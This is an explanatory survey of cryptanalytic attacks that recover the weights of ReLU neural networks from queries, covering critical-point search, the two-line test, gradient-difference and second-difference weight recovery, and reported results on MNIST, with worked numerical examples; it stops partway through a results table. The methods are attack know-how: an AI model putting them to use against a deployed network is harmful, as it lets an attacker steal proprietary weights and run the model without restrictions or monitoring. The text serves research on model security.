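# Recovering the weights of ReLU networks from critical points and piecewise-linear geometry

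## What is a ReLU network, and what can queries reveal about its weights?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by training on examples. The trained network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a score for each object the image might show. Parameter extraction is the attempt to recover the parameters from chosen inputs and the outputs they produce. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) traces the problem to work by Baum in 1991. Rolnick and Körding (2019) write in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that it had been widely assumed that outputs could not reveal a network's parameters, because the outputs depend on them in such a nonlinear way.

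That assumption often fails for ReLU networks, a very common kind of network, for a geometric reason. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, and the creases between the pieces lie where single neurons switch on or off.

### Neurons, layers and flat pieces

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a further number called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces any other sum with zero. A neuron is active at an input if its sum there is positive, and inactive otherwise.

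A ReLU network consists of layers of neurons. In a fully connected network, each neuron receives the outputs of every neuron in the layer before it, and the first layer receives the input. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The output layer computes weighted sums and adds biases but applies no ReLU. A common shorthand lists the widths in order, so a 784-128-1 network has 784 inputs (the pixels of a 28-by-28 image), one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output. It has 784·128 + 128 = 100,480 weights and 129 biases.

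Let the matrix A₁ hold the weights of the first layer, one row per neuron, and the vector b₁ its biases, and so on for later layers. A network with two hidden layers is then

f(x) = A₃ ReLU(A₂ ReLU(A₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where ReLU acts on each entry separately. Without the ReLUs the whole expression would collapse into one matrix and one constant. It still collapses with them, provided the set of active neurons stays fixed, because ReLU multiplies the sum of an active neuron by 1 and the sum of an inactive neuron by 0. Let D₁ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron of the first hidden layer and a 0 for each inactive one, and let D₂ do the same for the second. Around any input where no neuron's sum is exactly zero, D₁ and D₂ do not change, and

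f(x) = A₃D₂A₂D₁A₁ x + (A₃D₂A₂D₁b₁ + A₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

The product in front of x is a single matrix, and the bracket is a constant. With k hidden layers, the product becomes Aₖ₊₁DₖAₖ⋯D₁A₁ and the form stays the same, so a ReLU network of any depth is locally a linear map plus a constant. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used this fact in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* to build the attack that most later work extends.

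A linear region is a connected set of inputs at which the same neurons are active. Regions meet at critical points, which are inputs at which some neuron's sum is exactly zero. Carlini and colleagues also call these points witnesses. A neuron's critical points form its boundary. For a first-layer neuron, the sum is a weighted sum of the network's inputs, so the boundary is flat. It is a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane in general. A deeper neuron's inputs have already passed through ReLUs, so its boundary generally bends.

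Neighbouring regions usually have different linear maps, so queries can detect the crease between them. The maps can be the same, for example, when every neuron in some later layer is inactive. That layer's D is then all zeros, the product no longer depends on earlier layers, and the output stays constant even as earlier neurons switch on and off. Rolnick and Körding exclude such cases by assumption.

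### A network with two hidden neurons

The smallest useful example is a 2-2-1 network:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) + 1.

The first neuron has weights 3 and 4 and bias −5, and the second has weights 1 and −2 and bias 1. The output layer adds 2 times the first neuron's output, 3 times the second's, and 1. The first neuron's boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, and the second's is the line x₁ − 2x₂ = −1. The lines cross at (0.6, 0.8) and cut the plane into four regions, each with its own formula.

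| First neuron | Second neuron | f in this region | An input there | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 9x₁ + 2x₂ − 6 | (2, 1) | 14 |
| active | inactive | 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 9 | (0, 2) | 7 |
| inactive | active | 3x₁ − 6x₂ + 4 | (0, 0) | 4 |
| inactive | inactive | 1 | (−2, 0) | 1 |

Now suppose the weights are hidden and someone can only send queries, choosing an input and reading the output each time. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) notes that for a network with n inputs, n + 1 queries are enough to find the formula for any one region, as long as the points all lie in that region and do not line up in some degenerate way. The network here has two inputs, so three queries are enough. The outputs at (2, 1), (2.1, 1) and (2, 1.1) are 14, 14.9 and 14.2. Dividing each change in output by the step of 0.1 gives the slopes 9 and 2, so the constant is 14 − 9·2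 − 2·1 = −6. A slope estimated this way from two nearby queries is called a finite difference.

But the weights are still unknown. The slope 9 is 2·3 + 3·1, which combines weights from both neurons and the output layer, and many other networks have the same slope. For example, the single neuron ReLU(9x₁ + 2x₂ − 6) would give the same output for every query near (2, 1).

Finding the creases helps where more queries inside the region would not, because each crease belongs to one neuron. Tracing the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5 gives the first neuron's two weights and its bias, up to a common factor. That factor may be negative, so the line alone does not show on which side the neuron is active.

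### What the attacker knows and may do

Owners of networks have financial and security reasons to keep weights secret. Good training data, the search for a good design and the final training run all cost money, and anyone who copies the weights avoids this expense. Carlini and colleagues explain that someone who has the weights can also easily construct inputs that evade a spam or abuse filter, and can sometimes reconstruct recognisable faces from a model that learned to identify people. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, considered the largest language models and stressed that whoever holds the weights can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. Anthropic, which develops such models, gave a similar reason for caution in August 2026 and added that nobody can withdraw weights once they are out.

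The 2020 attack concerns much smaller networks, in a setting that favors the attacker. An owner hides the weights of a target network and answers queries about it. The attacker knows the architecture (the number of layers and their widths) and can submit any input, including vectors that resemble no natural image. The owner returns the raw output, before any conversion to probabilities or a class label. The network computes this output in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen significant decimal digits. The layers are fully connected and every activation is a ReLU. Carlini and colleagues also assume that the output is a single number, which loses no generality because an attacker who receives several can look at just one. The attacker cannot use timing, power consumption or other physical traces of the computation.

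Raw outputs give an attacker much more information than labels alone. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists five levels of access: the top label alone, the top label with its score, the few best labels with their scores, all the scores, and the raw outputs. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) notes that a label from K classes carries at most log₂K bits, which is about 3.3 bits for ten classes. A label also usually stays the same under the tiny input changes needed to compute a finite difference.

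The 64-bit arithmetic also matters. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) observe in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that polynomial-time query attacks rely on high precision and have worked only on relatively small or simple networks. They consider these attacks inapplicable to the larger 16-bit image models in their own study. Carlini and colleagues expected that most of their assumptions could be relaxed, but they called it fundamental that the activation function is ReLU, or at least piecewise linear.

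One reason to study this idealised setting is that it describes what some protective measures do not prevent. Under secure inference, for example, a user and an owner run a cryptographic protocol that computes a prediction without showing either party the other's data. The guarantee does not cover what the predictions themselves reveal. According to Carlini and colleagues, work in that area often assumes that this leak is small.

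### The comparison with a cipher

Carlini and colleagues argue that extraction is a problem of cryptanalysis. A block cipher is a function that uses a secret key to turn a plaintext into a ciphertext. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the adversary picks plaintexts, sees their ciphertexts, uses them to pick more, and tries to find the key. Extraction is similar, with the weights as the key, the queries as the plaintexts and the outputs as the ciphertexts. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand this attack, even though that is their main design goal. Designers of neural networks aim for accuracy and do not consider the attack, so it would be very surprising if networks resisted it. This argument gives a reason to expect extraction to work, but not a method for doing it.

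Networks differ from ciphers in several ways. Ciphers use exact arithmetic on finite sets, whereas networks compute with approximations to real numbers. This hinders the attacker because rounding makes every measurement imprecise, which Carlini and colleagues call the largest difference in practice. It also helps the attacker because a network has slopes, so a small change in the input produces a small, proportionate change in the output. Near (2, 1) in the example, raising x₁ by 0.001 raises the output by 0.009, while changing one bit of the plaintext in a good cipher scrambles the whole ciphertext.

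Networks also map many inputs to the same output. They take in hundreds of numbers and return a few, and in the example every input in the fourth region gives the output 1. A closer analogy might be the message authentication code, a keyed function that condenses a long message into a short tag. The analogy is still poor, because a good code makes it hard to find a second message with the same tag, while different inputs to a network normally can share an output.

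Success is also defined differently for ciphers and networks. A cryptographer may count a cipher as broken once its output can be distinguished from random noise, even if no part of the key has been recovered. Distinguishing a network's output from noise would be worthless, and Carlini and colleagues count only the recovery of actual parameters. Qaiss and colleagues, who try to read weights from a chip's power consumption, stress that the standard for networks can also be looser, because an approximate copy of a model is often enough for a thief, while a stolen key must be exact.

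### When a copy counts as a copy

Identical weights are too much to ask. Reordering the neurons of a layer, or doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged, so no set of queries can tell such versions apart. The sensible target is functional equivalence, the same output on every input. Carlini and colleagues use a version with two tolerances. Two networks f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S of inputs if, for x drawn at random from S,

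Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Two networks are (ε, δ)-equivalent if their outputs differ by at most ε except on a share δ of the inputs. If a copy of the example network has −5.001 in place of the bias −5, the first neuron's output is off by at most 0.001. The output layer doubles that error, so the copy is (0.002, 0)-equivalent to the original on the whole plane.

Another copy might lack the first neuron entirely. If S is the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, that neuron is active only in a corner triangle with an area of 1/6. The copy is therefore (0, 1/6)-equivalent to the original, since the two agree exactly on the other five sixths of the square. But at the corner (1, 1), the copy outputs 1 and the original outputs 5. Because a copy can meet a loose δ while missing an entire neuron, Carlini and colleagues report errors for both δ = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0. Random testing can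 support a small δ but can't establish that δ = 0. Jagielski and colleagues proved that checking exact equivalence is NP-hard in general, even when both sets of weights are known, so no known method is fast on every case.

This is a much stricter demand than training an imitation, the more familiar way to copy a model, in which a new network is trained to reproduce the target's answers. Jagielski and colleagues measured how often such an imitation agrees with its target under very favourable conditions, giving the new network the target's own training images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The predicted labels matched on 93.4% of test images but on only 60.2% of random inputs. Reusing the target's random starting weights and its order of training examples raised these figures to no more than 93.7% and 65.7%. An imitation's answers therefore depend heavily on chance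 details of its training when the inputs are unlike the data it has seen.

Agreement of 93% may be enough for an attacker who wants a working classifier, but it is weak evidence about the weights. Even higher agreement does not show that the weights were recovered correctly. Biswas and colleagues rebuilt small classifiers with some help from the targets' internals and reached between 98.9% and 99.9% agreement on 5,000 fresh inputs. When they withheld the target's weights from the step that decides on which side of its boundary each neuron is active, those decisions became less accurate, but the final agreement stayed high.

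Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on recovering the weights directly. Suppose each input coordinate can take p values. For any k, there are networks with layers only 3k neurons wide that output zero on all but a fraction p⁻ᵏ of the inputs. Until a query lands in that fraction, the network looks like one that always outputs zero, and in the worst case an attacker needs on the order of pᵏ queries to find a nonzero output. With 8-bit pixels (p = 256) and k = 4, that is about four billion queries. Any efficient attack therefore has to assume that the target's creases are easier to find than this, and its first task is to find them.

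## How is an input that switches a neuron found?

A random query lands exactly on a crease with probability zero, so an attacker has to search for one, usually along a line. The attacker picks a random point u and a random direction v, and queries the target network at inputs of the form u + tv. This reduces the search to one variable, t, however many inputs the network has. Because the network is linear within each region, the output plotted against t consists of straight pieces joined at kinks, and each kink is a critical point of some neuron.

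Take the example network again, f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) + 1, with u = (0, 1) and v = (1, 0). The line is x₂ = 1, and t is simply x₁. Along it the two neurons' sums are 3t − 1 and t − 1, so the output is

- 1 for t up to 1/3,
- 6t − 1 for t between 1/3 and 1,
- 9t − 4 for t above 1.

The kink at t = 1/3 is a critical point of the first neuron, and the kink at t = 1 is a critical point of the second. An attacker who sees only outputs has to locate both.

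### Why one long line can reach the whole first layer

A first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b has the sum (w·v)t + (w·u + b) at the input u + tv, which is linear in t. Unless w·v is zero, which has probability zero for a random v, the sum passes through zero exactly once, at t = −(w·u + b)/(w·v). An infinite line in a random direction therefore crosses every first-layer boundary once.

A real search covers a finite stretch of the line at a finite resolution, so it can fail in two ways. A crossing may lie beyond the stretch, or two crossings may lie too close together to separate. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, bounded both probabilities for networks with one hidden layer of h neurons and no biases. They draw every entry of u and v independently from a standard normal distribution. For a single neuron that crosses zero at t,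 the chance of a distant crossing satisfies

P(|t| ≥ l) ≤ 2/(πl).

Without a bias, t is −(w·u)/(w·v), a ratio of two independent normal variables, so it follows the Cauchy distribution. This distribution has heavy tails because the line is occasionally almost parallel to the boundary and meets it very far away.

The bound on close crossings depends on how different the two neurons are. Let a and b be their weight vectors scaled to length 1, and suppose |a·b| ≤ 1 − c, so that c is small when the boundaries are nearly parallel. If the crossings are at t₁ and t₂, then

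P(|t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε) ≤ 3^(4/3) · (ε/c)^(2/3).

Milli and colleagues write t₁ − t₂ as a fraction, which can be tiny only if its numerator is small or its denominator is large. They bound the probability of each case separately and choose the cutoff that minimizes the sum of the two bounds, which gives the exponent 2/3.

They then add up the chances over all neurons and pairs, and search the range from −h² to h². The chance that any crossing falls outside this range is at most h · 2/(πh²) = 2/(πh). This bound is 0.5% for 128 neurons but 32% for two, so a small network needs a wider range. Doubling the range adds only one step to a search that halves its interval each time. Keeping the chance of any close pair among 128 neurons below 1% requires an ε of about 5·10⁻¹¹ times c.

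That requirement is very conservative. When two weight vectors are perpendicular, their crossings are independent Cauchy variables, and the probability that the crossings lie within a small ε of each other is about ε/π. For ε = 10⁻⁶ this is about 3·10⁻⁷, while the bound is 4·10⁻⁴.

Jagielski and colleagues kept the range from −h² to h² for networks with biases. The bound does not strictly cover this case, because a bias that is large compared with the neuron's weights moves the crossing further out. Using this range also requires that the attacker can submit any input, since with 128 neurons t runs from −16,384 to 16,384. If a service accepted only values between 0 and 1, the attacker could search only a short segment, which may miss some boundaries.

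### Halving the interval

Milli and colleagues assume that each of the attacker's queries returns both the output and its gradient, the list of the output's slopes with respect to every input. They were concerned that companies might publish such gradients as explanations, since a gradient shows which pixels of an image most affect the result.

The gradient is constant within a linear region, so if it differs between two points on the line, at least one kink lies between them. The attacker queries the midpoint and keeps the left half if the gradient there differs from the gradient at the left end, and otherwise keeps the right half. In the example, the search starts with the interval from −1 to 2, where the slope along the line is 0 at the left end and 9 at the right. The slope at the midpoint, 0.5, is 6, so the left half contains a kink. The next three midpoints, −0.25, 0.125 and 0.3125,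 all have slope 0, so the left end moves to each in turn. After four steps, the interval runs from 0.3125 to 0.5 and contains the kink at 1/3.

Once the interval is shorter than ε, the attacker records the gradients on both sides and starts the next search just to the right. After h successful searches, the attacker has found every neuron once. Each step halves the interval, so the 128-neuron figures above imply about 50 steps per neuron if c is close to 1. The full search takes on the order of h·log(h/δ) gradient queries to succeed with probability 1 − δ. This count does not depend on the number of inputs, because one gradient query returns the derivatives for all of them.

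An attacker without access to gradients can estimate the slope along the line by a finite difference, but a single slope gives less information than a full gradient. If the output bends upwards at one kink and downwards by the same amount at the next, the slopes before and after the pair are equal, and a search that compares only those slopes skips the interval. Milli and colleagues avoid this by comparing full gradients and assuming that the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent. The difference between two gradients is then a sum of independent vectors, one for each neuron that has switched, which cannot be zero.

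Rolnick and Körding used outputs alone and looked for all the kinks on a segment at once. Their search keeps an ordered list of points, which starts with the segment's two ends and its midpoint. For every three consecutive points x₁, x₂, x₃, it compares the average slope from x₁ to x₂ with the average slope from x₂ to x₃. If the slopes agree, it drops x₂; otherwise, it adds the points (x₁ + 2x₂)/3 and (x₃ + 2x₂)/3. Placing the new points closer to x₂ than to the outer points favours the middle of the segment, where they expected most kinks.

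On the example's stretch from 0 to 2, the list starts as 0, 1, 2 with outputs 1, 5, 14. The average slopes, 4 and 9, differ, so the search adds 2/3 and 4/3, where the outputs are 3 and 8. The four slopes are now 3, 6, 9 and 9. The last two agree, so the search drops 4/3. The slopes on either side of 2/3 and of 1 still differ, so it adds new points around those two. Over further rounds, the points gather at 1/3 and 1.

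The early comparisons span wide gaps, so rounding affects them less than it affects slopes taken over tiny steps. The method still needs about as many queries as bisection. Each round shrinks the gap around a kink by a constant factor, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of bits of precision.

### The two-line test

Jagielski and colleagues removed that dependence on precision. If an interval contains exactly one kink, the output there consists of two straight lines, so they compute where the lines intersect instead of approaching the kink step by step.

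Let the interval run from t₁ to t₂, with outputs y₁ and y₂ at its ends. Two more queries, each a tiny step inside the interval, give the slopes m₁ at the left end and m₂ at the right by finite differences. The left line is y₁ + m₁(t − t₁) and the right line is y₂ + m₂(t − t₂). Setting them equal gives the candidate

t\* = t₁ + (y₂ − y₁ − (t₂ − t₁)m₂)/(m₁ − m₂),

where the output should be ŷ = y₁ + m₁(t\* − t₁). A fifth query, at t\* itself, checks the prediction. If the output equals ŷ, the test accepts t\* as a critical point. If it does not, the interval contains more than one kink, and the attacker splits it and tries again.

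| Interval | y₁, m₁ | y₂, m₂ | Candidate t\* | Predicted | Observed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.9 | 1, 0 | 4.4, 6 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | accept |
| 0 to 2 | 1, 0 | 14, 9 | 5/9 | 1 | 7/3 | reject |
| 0.9 to 2 | 4.4, 6 | 14, 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 | accept |

According to Jagielski and colleagues, this constant number of queries locates the kink to more than 20 bits of precision, or about one part in a million. Bisection needs 20 steps for the same precision, and each step takes two queries if the attacker has to estimate the slope. The method uses fewer queries than bisection only once a kink is alone in its interval. Before that, the attacker still has to split intervals, but the number of splits depends on how closely the kinks are spaced, not on the precision the attacker wants.

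### When the test accepts a wrong point

The check at t\* can succeed by accident. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the test may then report a false critical point and miss the real ones in the interval, but they say that such pathological cases do not occur in practice.

Two kinks are enough to produce one. Suppose the slope changes by s₁ at k₁ and by s₂ at k₂. A little algebra shows that the two end lines meet at

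t\* = (s₁k₁ + s₂k₂)/(s₁ + s₂).

If both changes have the same sign, t\* is a weighted average of the kink positions and falls between them. The output there differs from the prediction, so the test correctly rejects. In the example the changes are 6 and 3, which gives the 5/9 in the table. If the signs are opposite, t\* falls outside the pair, where the output still follows one of the two end lines and so matches the prediction, unless another kink intervenes.

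If the second neuron's outgoing weight in the example is −3 instead of 3, the output beyond t = 1 is 3t + 2. For the interval from 0 to 2, the end lines then meet at t = −1/3, where the predicted and observed outputs are both 1. The test as stated accepts this point, although it has no kink and lies outside the interval. With a weight of −9 and the interval from 0 to 3, the test wrongly accepts t = 7/3, which is inside the interval.

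*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) closed both gaps. Its method accepts t\* only if it lies in the interval and the slopes immediately to its left and right differ. The first condition excludes −1/3, and the second excludes 7/3, where the slope is −3 on both sides. An interval whose end slopes agree can still contain kinks, so the method declares it straight only if the output at the midpoint is the average of the end values and the slopes on both sides of the midpoint match those at the ends. After these checks, a false acceptance requires the end lines to cross exactly at one of several kinks, which is extremely unlikely for weights in no special relation to each other.

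Later attacks kept this search. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* reuses it for PReLU activations, since the search relies only on linear regions. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) finds its critical points by the two-line test with splitting. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (November 2026) still describes a search along an input line as the first step of extraction.

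### Reaching every neuron in a deep network

With several hidden layers, one line may no longer be enough. A deeper neuron's sum is a piecewise-linear function of t, so it can pass through zero several times or not at all. Rolnick and Körding point out that a deeper neuron's boundary can also close on itself, and random lines may then have trouble hitting it. A kink in the output also does not directly identify the neuron or layer that caused it. Carlini and colleagues work out which critical points belong to the same neuron by measuring the weights at each point and looking for measurements that agree, so they need at least two critical points for every neuron they want to recover.

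Carlini and colleagues call for many more than N·log N critical points for a network with N hidden neurons, based on the coupon collector's problem. Someone who draws coupons at random from N equally likely kinds needs about N·ln N draws to see every kind, because the last few missing kinds take so long to appear. If every critical point were equally likely to belong to any of the 40 hidden neurons in a 10-20-20-1 network, an attacker would need about 171 points on average to see each neuron once, and somewhat more to see each twice. By a similar argument, Rolnick and Körding expect about log n₁ long segments to be enough for a first layer of n₁ neurons, provided the biases are bounded. They place these segments far from the origin, where boundaries are less crowded.

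The assumption of equal chances is the weak point. Canales-Martínez and colleagues measured how long it took to collect the 200 critical points per neuron that their method uses to determine neuron signs. This took about 10 seconds per neuron in a network with random weights, and around 110 seconds in a network of comparable size trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They attribute the difference partly to neurons that are off for almost every input. Times also varied within one layer of the trained network, where most of the neurons they list took about 130 seconds but one took 597. The search may miss a neuron that almost never switches, though a copy of the network without that neuron's kink will then be wrong only on the rare inputs where the neuron does switch.

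If the number of kinks on a line grew exponentially with depth, listing them would be infeasible, and in some networks it does grow this way. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, cite a construction by Telgarsky in which 3n + 4 neurons produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth. However, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases destroys most of the teeth.

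Hanin and Rolnick proved that, for randomly initialised networks, the average number of linear regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, whatever the depth. Intuitively, a neuron's sum does not usually rise and fall many times along the line, so it hits zero only a few times, and each neuron adds a roughly constant number of kinks.

An attacker usually faces a trained network, and the evidence for trained networks is experimental. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with three hidden layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and counted the regions along lines through the origin and a random training image. Before training, there was about one region per neuron. The number fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value over 20 passes through the data. If the same holds for the attacker's lines,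 each line contributes about N critical points, so on the order of log N lines supply the N·log N points that the coupon argument requires.

In the same experiments, the average distance from a random input to the nearest boundary was between 0.4/N and 1.5/N, or between 0.01 and 0.04 for 40 neurons. A finite-difference step used to measure a slope has to be much shorter than this, or it will often cross a boundary. Individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude, so any fixed step can still cross a boundary at some inputs.

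### Skipping the kinks already known

As an attack moves to deeper layers, more and more of the kinks on a new line belong to neurons it has already recovered. To avoid using queries to find these kinks again, Carlini and colleagues compute where the recovered neurons switch along the line, which takes no queries. They then cut the line at those points and search each piece separately. If the recovered layers are accurate, every kink found inside a piece belongs to a neuron not yet recovered.

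The cuts also make the two-line test succeed sooner. Suppose the attacker already knew the first neuron of the example and could compute its kink at 1/3. That kink splits the interval from 0 to 2, which the test rejected, into two. From 0 to 1/3 the output is constant. From 1/3 to 2 the slopes at the ends are 6 and 9, and the lines meet at t = 1 with a predicted output of 5. A single query at that point confirms the prediction.

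## How does one critical point reveal a first-layer neuron's weights?

At a critical point, some neuron's sum is zero. This gives the attacker only one equation, which is far too little to determine hundreds of weights, so the attacker gets the rest of the information from the gradients on the two sides of the point. Crossing from one side to the other switches that neuron on or off and leaves every other neuron's state unchanged. Subtracting one gradient from the other therefore leaves only that neuron's contribution.

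### The change in gradient

Take a network with one hidden layer. Let wᵢ be the row of incoming weights of neuron i, bᵢ its bias and aᵢ its outgoing weight. An active neuron contributes aᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) to the output, so it adds aᵢwᵢ to the gradient. An inactive neuron adds nothing. Therefore

∇f(x) = the sum of aᵢwᵢ over all neurons active at x.

Now let x⁻ and x⁺ be two inputs close together on opposite sides of neuron j's boundary, with no other boundary between them. The two sums have the same terms, except that aⱼwⱼ appears in only one of them. Subtracting gives

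∇f(x⁺) − ∇f(x⁻) = ± aⱼwⱼ,

with a plus if the neuron is active at x⁺ and a minus if it is active at x⁻. The change in gradient is the neuron's weight row times one unknown number.

In the running example, the line x₂ = 1 crosses the first neuron's boundary at (1/3, 1). The gradient is (0, 0) just to the left and (6, 8) just to the right. The change, (6, 8), is the neuron's true row (3, 4) times its outgoing weight 2. An attacker cannot separate these two factors, but dividing the change by its first entry cancels the unknown outgoing weight and leaves (1, 4/3). This is the neuron's signature, which is its row up to a factor.

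The critical point x\* then gives the bias. The neuron's sum is zero there, so bⱼ = −wⱼ·x\*, which here is −(1·1/3 + 4/3·1) = −5/3. The recovered weights and bias (1, 4/3 and −5/3) are the true values (3, 4 and −5) divided by 3.

At (1, 1), on the second neuron's boundary, the gradient changes from (6, 8) to (9, 2). The first neuron is active on both sides, so its contribution of (6, 8) cancels in the subtraction, and the change is (3, −6). Dividing by the first entry gives the signature (1, −2), and the bias is −(1·1 − 2·1) = 1. The signature equals the true row here only because the true row starts with 1.

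A positive factor does not matter, since the outgoing weight can absorb it. Suppose the attacker has also settled on which side of its boundary each neuron is active, which takes separate measurements. The copy must then have the form

p·ReLU(x₁ + (4/3)x₂ − 5/3) + q·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) + r,

and three queries determine p, q and r. At (−2, 0) both neurons are inactive and the output is 1, so r = 1. At (0, 2) the first neuron outputs 1, the second outputs 0 and the network returns 7, so p = 6. At (0, 0) only the second neuron is active, it outputs 1 and the network returns 4, so q = 3. The result gives the same output as the target on every input, though four of its nine numbers differ from the target's.

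Dividing the row by its first entry fails if that entry is zero and magnifies measurement errors if it is close to zero. Abad and colleagues instead scale the row to length 1 and choose the sign that makes its first nonzero entry positive. The first neuron's row then becomes (0.6, 0.8), with bias −1.

They also extend the identity to networks with several outputs. The gradient becomes a matrix with one row per output, and crossing a neuron's boundary changes this matrix by the product of the neuron's column of outgoing weights and its weight row. If the example network had a second output, with an outgoing weight of 5 from the first neuron, the two outputs' gradients would change by (6, 8) and (15, 20) at (1/3, 1). Both are multiples of (3, 4), so each output provides another measurement of the same row. The outgoing weights are in the same ratio as the first entries, 6 to 15, or 2 to 5.

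### If the attacker can query gradients

With gradient queries, the search for a critical point already yields the gradients on both sides of it, so subtracting one from the other completes the measurement. Milli and colleagues used this to prove a recovery theorem for networks with one hidden layer of h neurons and no biases. They assume that every weight row has length 1 and that the rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Their algorithm recovers a function identical to the target with probability at least 1 − δ, and otherwise reports failure. It uses O(h log(h/δ)) queries, the same order as the search alone.

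The assumptions about length and direction don't make the result less general, because rows can be rescaled and, without biases, two neurons with the same direction can be merged into one. Linear independence does restrict the result, since it rules out any network with more hidden neurons than inputs. Vaikuntanathan, Ozer and Yun (2026) note in *Lecture 19* of an MIT course that Chen, Klivans and Meka later removed the need for these assumptions.

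Milli and colleagues' query count is close to the minimum. A network with d inputs and h hidden neurons has dh + h weights in this setting, and a gradient query returns about d numbers, so any method needs at least about h queries. Their count exceeds this by only a logarithmic factor.

An attacker who sees only outputs can estimate the gradient by finite differences, taking a small step s along each input coordinate. This takes about d output queries per gradient, which raises the total to O(dh log(h/δ)). The estimate is exact if all the queried points lie in one linear region. Milli and colleagues show that the probability of any estimate crossing a boundary between regions is at most 2lhs/ε, where the search covers −l to l at resolution ε.

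That guarantee holds in exact arithmetic. For 128 neurons, with l = 128² and the ε of about 5·10⁻¹¹ required by the spacing of the kinks, keeping this bound below 1% requires a step of about 10⁻¹⁹. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 10⁻¹⁹ to an input near 1 does not change it. The bound is conservative and larger steps usually work, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

Gradients also help an attacker who only wants to imitate the network. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's predictions, lists the theorem together with an experiment in which Milli and colleagues trained a new network to match the target's gradients as well as its predictions. When the target was a small image network trained on MNIST, the imitation reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries using predictions alone.

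### If the attacker sees only outputs

Jagielski and colleagues located each critical point using only slopes along the line, then measured the neuron's weights once, at that point, instead of estimating a full gradient at every step of the search. This removes the logarithm and brings the total to O(dh), which matches the number of unknown weights up to a constant factor.

Their measurement is a second difference, the slope just ahead of the critical point minus the slope just behind it, in a chosen direction e. If x\* is an exact critical point and the step s crosses no other boundary, this equals

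(f(x\* + se) + f(x\* − se) − 2f(x\*)) / s.

As one input coordinate increases through the critical point, the output's slope changes by the outgoing weight times the absolute value of that coordinate's incoming weight. This change doesn't reveal the incoming weight's sign, because the sign only determines whether the neuron is active above the critical point (positive) or below it (negative), and the slope changes by the same amount in the same direction in both cases.

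So the second differences give only the absolute values of the ratios between weights. To find the relative signs, Jagielski and colleagues also take steps that raise or lower two coordinates by the same amount. The effects of the two weights add up if their signs match and partly cancel if they differ. The table shows this with s = 0.1 for the second neuron of the example at (1, 1), where the output is 5.

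| Direction | Output ahead | Output behind | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5.9 | 4.4 | 3 |
| x₂ | 5.8 | 4.8 | 6 |
| x₁ and x₂ together | 6.4 | 3.9 | 3 |

The first two rows give an absolute ratio of 6/3 = 2, so the signature is either (1, 2) or (1, −2). If the weights had the same sign, the value in the combined direction would be 3 + 6 = 9. The observed value is 3, the difference between 6 and 3, so the signs are opposite and the signature is (1, −2). At (1/3, 1), on the first neuron's boundary, the three second differences would be 6, 8 and 14. Since 14 = 6 + 8, that neuron's weights have the same sign.

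With d inputs, comparing the first coordinate with each of the others takes d − 1 combined directions and fixes the sign of every weight relative to the first. The sign of the whole row remains unknown, because measurements at the crease itself can't distinguish a row and bias from their negatives.

The attacker can also do without the sums of coordinates by picking one point on each side of the boundary and measuring every slope at those two points. Subtracting the slopes at one point from those at the other then gives the entries with their relative signs, as it does with true gradients. The formula in Carlini and colleagues' 2020 paper works this way. Both points must be far enough from the boundary that the steps used to measure the slopes do not cross it.

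Abad and colleagues compared the two methods' query counts on networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer. Estimating the whole gradient on each side takes 785 queries per side, or 1,570 for one neuron. Their version of the coordinate-by-coordinate method took 6,268, which matches four queries for each of the 784 coordinates and each of the 783 sums. At 64-bit precision, both methods recovered the row's direction to within the limits of the arithmetic, so the extra queries did not visibly improve accuracy.

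### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Jagielski and colleagues tested their attack on networks with one hidden layer of 16 to 512 neurons, trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They trained five networks of each size and compared the labels predicted by each copy and its target on the test images. The averages for MNIST, which has 10,000 test images, were as follows.

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Queries | Same label |
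|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 16 | 2^17.2, about 150,000 | 100% |
| 25,000 | 32 | 2^18.2, about 300,000 | 100% |
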